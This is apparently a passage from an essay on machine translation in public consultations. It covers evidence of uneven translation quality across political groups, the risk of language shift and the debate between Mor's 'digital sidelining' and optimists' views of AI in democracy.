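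Perplexity alone does not show that a translation is bad. Lerner and Yvon therefore tested translation on European Parliament speeches available in 21 languages, which give 420 language pairs. The worse a model predicted a political group's speeches, the worse it tended to translate them. The correlations ranged from -0.64 to -0.95 on the more sensitive of two quality measures, but they are based on only eight groups.

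In the European speeches, models handled the centre-right group as well as the social democrats, but did worse on the Greens, the liberals and the radical left, so the results don't show a simple bias towards the left. Models did nearly as well on one Eurosceptic group on the right as on the two big groups. They seem to handle the largest, longest-established groups best, perhaps because more of the training text resembles those groups' speeches. The Greens also shared their group with regional parties from Wales, Scotland and Catalonia, so some of the politicians most likely to speak for smaller languages sat in a poorly handled group, although the speeches of its Green majority may explain the group's poor result.

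Fine-tuning hardly changed the pattern, so developers cannot count on later training to remove it. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may translate texts from every party well enough for the differences to matter less. The test also used formal texts, mostly in European languages, so it is weak evidence about comments in Wolof or Quechua. But it shows that an average quality score is not enough for a public consultation. In a consultation on immigration, organisers should check translations of comments for and against it separately, ideally with reviewers from both sides. Otherwise officials could receive worse translations of nationalist comments than of others, and the people who wrote them could fairly complain.

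### The risk from good translation

If software eventually translated everything well, speakers of a small language might lose the reason to maintain their own media and public debate. A publisher may stop paying Welsh-speaking reporters if an English newspaper is available in excellent Welsh for almost nothing. People would still speak Welsh, but they would read more about London than about Cardiff and have fewer places to argue with one another. Later they might stop passing the language on to their children, which linguists call language shift.

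Translation could also slow language shift, because it removes one of the strongest reasons to switch. Many Irish speakers in the nineteenth century turned to English partly because politics and work required it. If officials and employers had been able to understand Irish, fewer people would have needed to switch. Researchers would have to follow communities for years before and after good translation became available to find out which effect is stronger, and the technology is too new for that.

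The indirect evidence suggests that people have reasons to keep a language besides being understood. Every member of the Biergerkommitee who answered the language questions understood French well, so the assembly could have worked entirely in French. Yet ten of the 12 who answered a question about using a single language did not want to. Members told Verhasselt that switching languages felt authentic because they did it every day. This is a small group in a rich country whose national language has state support, and speakers of a language without schools or broadcasters may feel more pressure to give it up.

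Earlier cases suggest that translation into a small language helps when speakers already have somewhere to use the language together, and that it may do harm when it replaces the people who write in it. The Welsh Bible strengthened Welsh because congregations used it together, whereas the machine-translated articles on the Greenlandic Wikipedia had no community of speakers supporting them.

Most consultation tools translate only from the citizen's language into the official's. The official sees all the comments, but a Wolof speaker may never see what other Wolof speakers wrote. A tool could show people the original comments in their own language and let them reply to one another before it translates anything. The language groups in Luxembourg's climate assembly gave members something similar, though the organisers set them up partly to save money. A consultation like this would come closer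 to a counterpublic in Fraser's sense.

### Digital sidelining and the optimists' case

Mor calls the way technology excludes speakers of marginalised languages "digital sidelining" and analyses it using Fraser's idea of parity, which in Fraser's later work depends on distribution, recognition and representation. Mor argues that these speakers are denied all three. In distribution, they get a smaller share of what language models offer and face more wrongful penalties from governments and platforms whose software misreads them. In recognition, institutions treat their languages as worth less. In representation, they have little say in the decisions that affect them.

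This claim is stronger than saying that the tools work badly, since better translation would address only part of the first problem. The Luxembourg assemblies fit Mor's account in some ways. Foreigners and people without degrees were underrepresented even where interpreters were present, and the organisers chose not to recruit in Portuguese. Mor also notes that developers' filters can remove the English of Black and Hispanic Americans from training data, so even English speakers can lose out if they speak a non-standard variety.

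Enríquez and colleagues expect the opposite. They list accessibility across languages and levels of literacy among the conditions for using AI well in a democracy, and they want AI to amplify marginalised voices. Evidence that translation quality is rising in many low-resource languages supports their view. The higher turnout of foreigners at the assembly with interpreters also supports it, if the interpreters were the reason they came, because software could offer something similar to towns that cannot pay for interpreters. But this evidence is indirect, and no one has yet published a comparison of turnout with and without AI tools.

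Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the tools with. In the invented consultation, losing 40 per cent of the minority's contributions looks unfair beside losing 5 per cent of the majority's. But the city might otherwise have accepted comments only in the majority language, which perhaps only 30 of the 100 minority-language speakers could have written. If 21 of those 30 wanted hospital interpreters, their proposal would have made up about 2.3 per cent of the record, half its share with the flawed software. In that case the minority would have gained from the software, as the optimists argue, although the two groups would remain unequal, as Mor argues.

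Translation software could leave participants worse off where it replaces human interpreters. The European Union's citizens' panels provide interpretation in 24 languages. If they replaced interpreters with software that handles Maltese or Irish less well than French, some members would lose a service they now have. According to forum's *Multilingual Deliberative Democracy*, critics of translated deliberation object that it takes time, money and staff. A finance ministry could use the same argument to replace interpreters with software.

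Better software alone would not ensure fair representation, because people still decide which languages a consultation accepts, who checks the translations and how much support a proposal needs to appear in the report. In the example, the organisers' 5 per cent threshold did as much damage as the errors. Minority-language speakers on the organising committee could have asked for a lower threshold or a separate count before the consultation opened.
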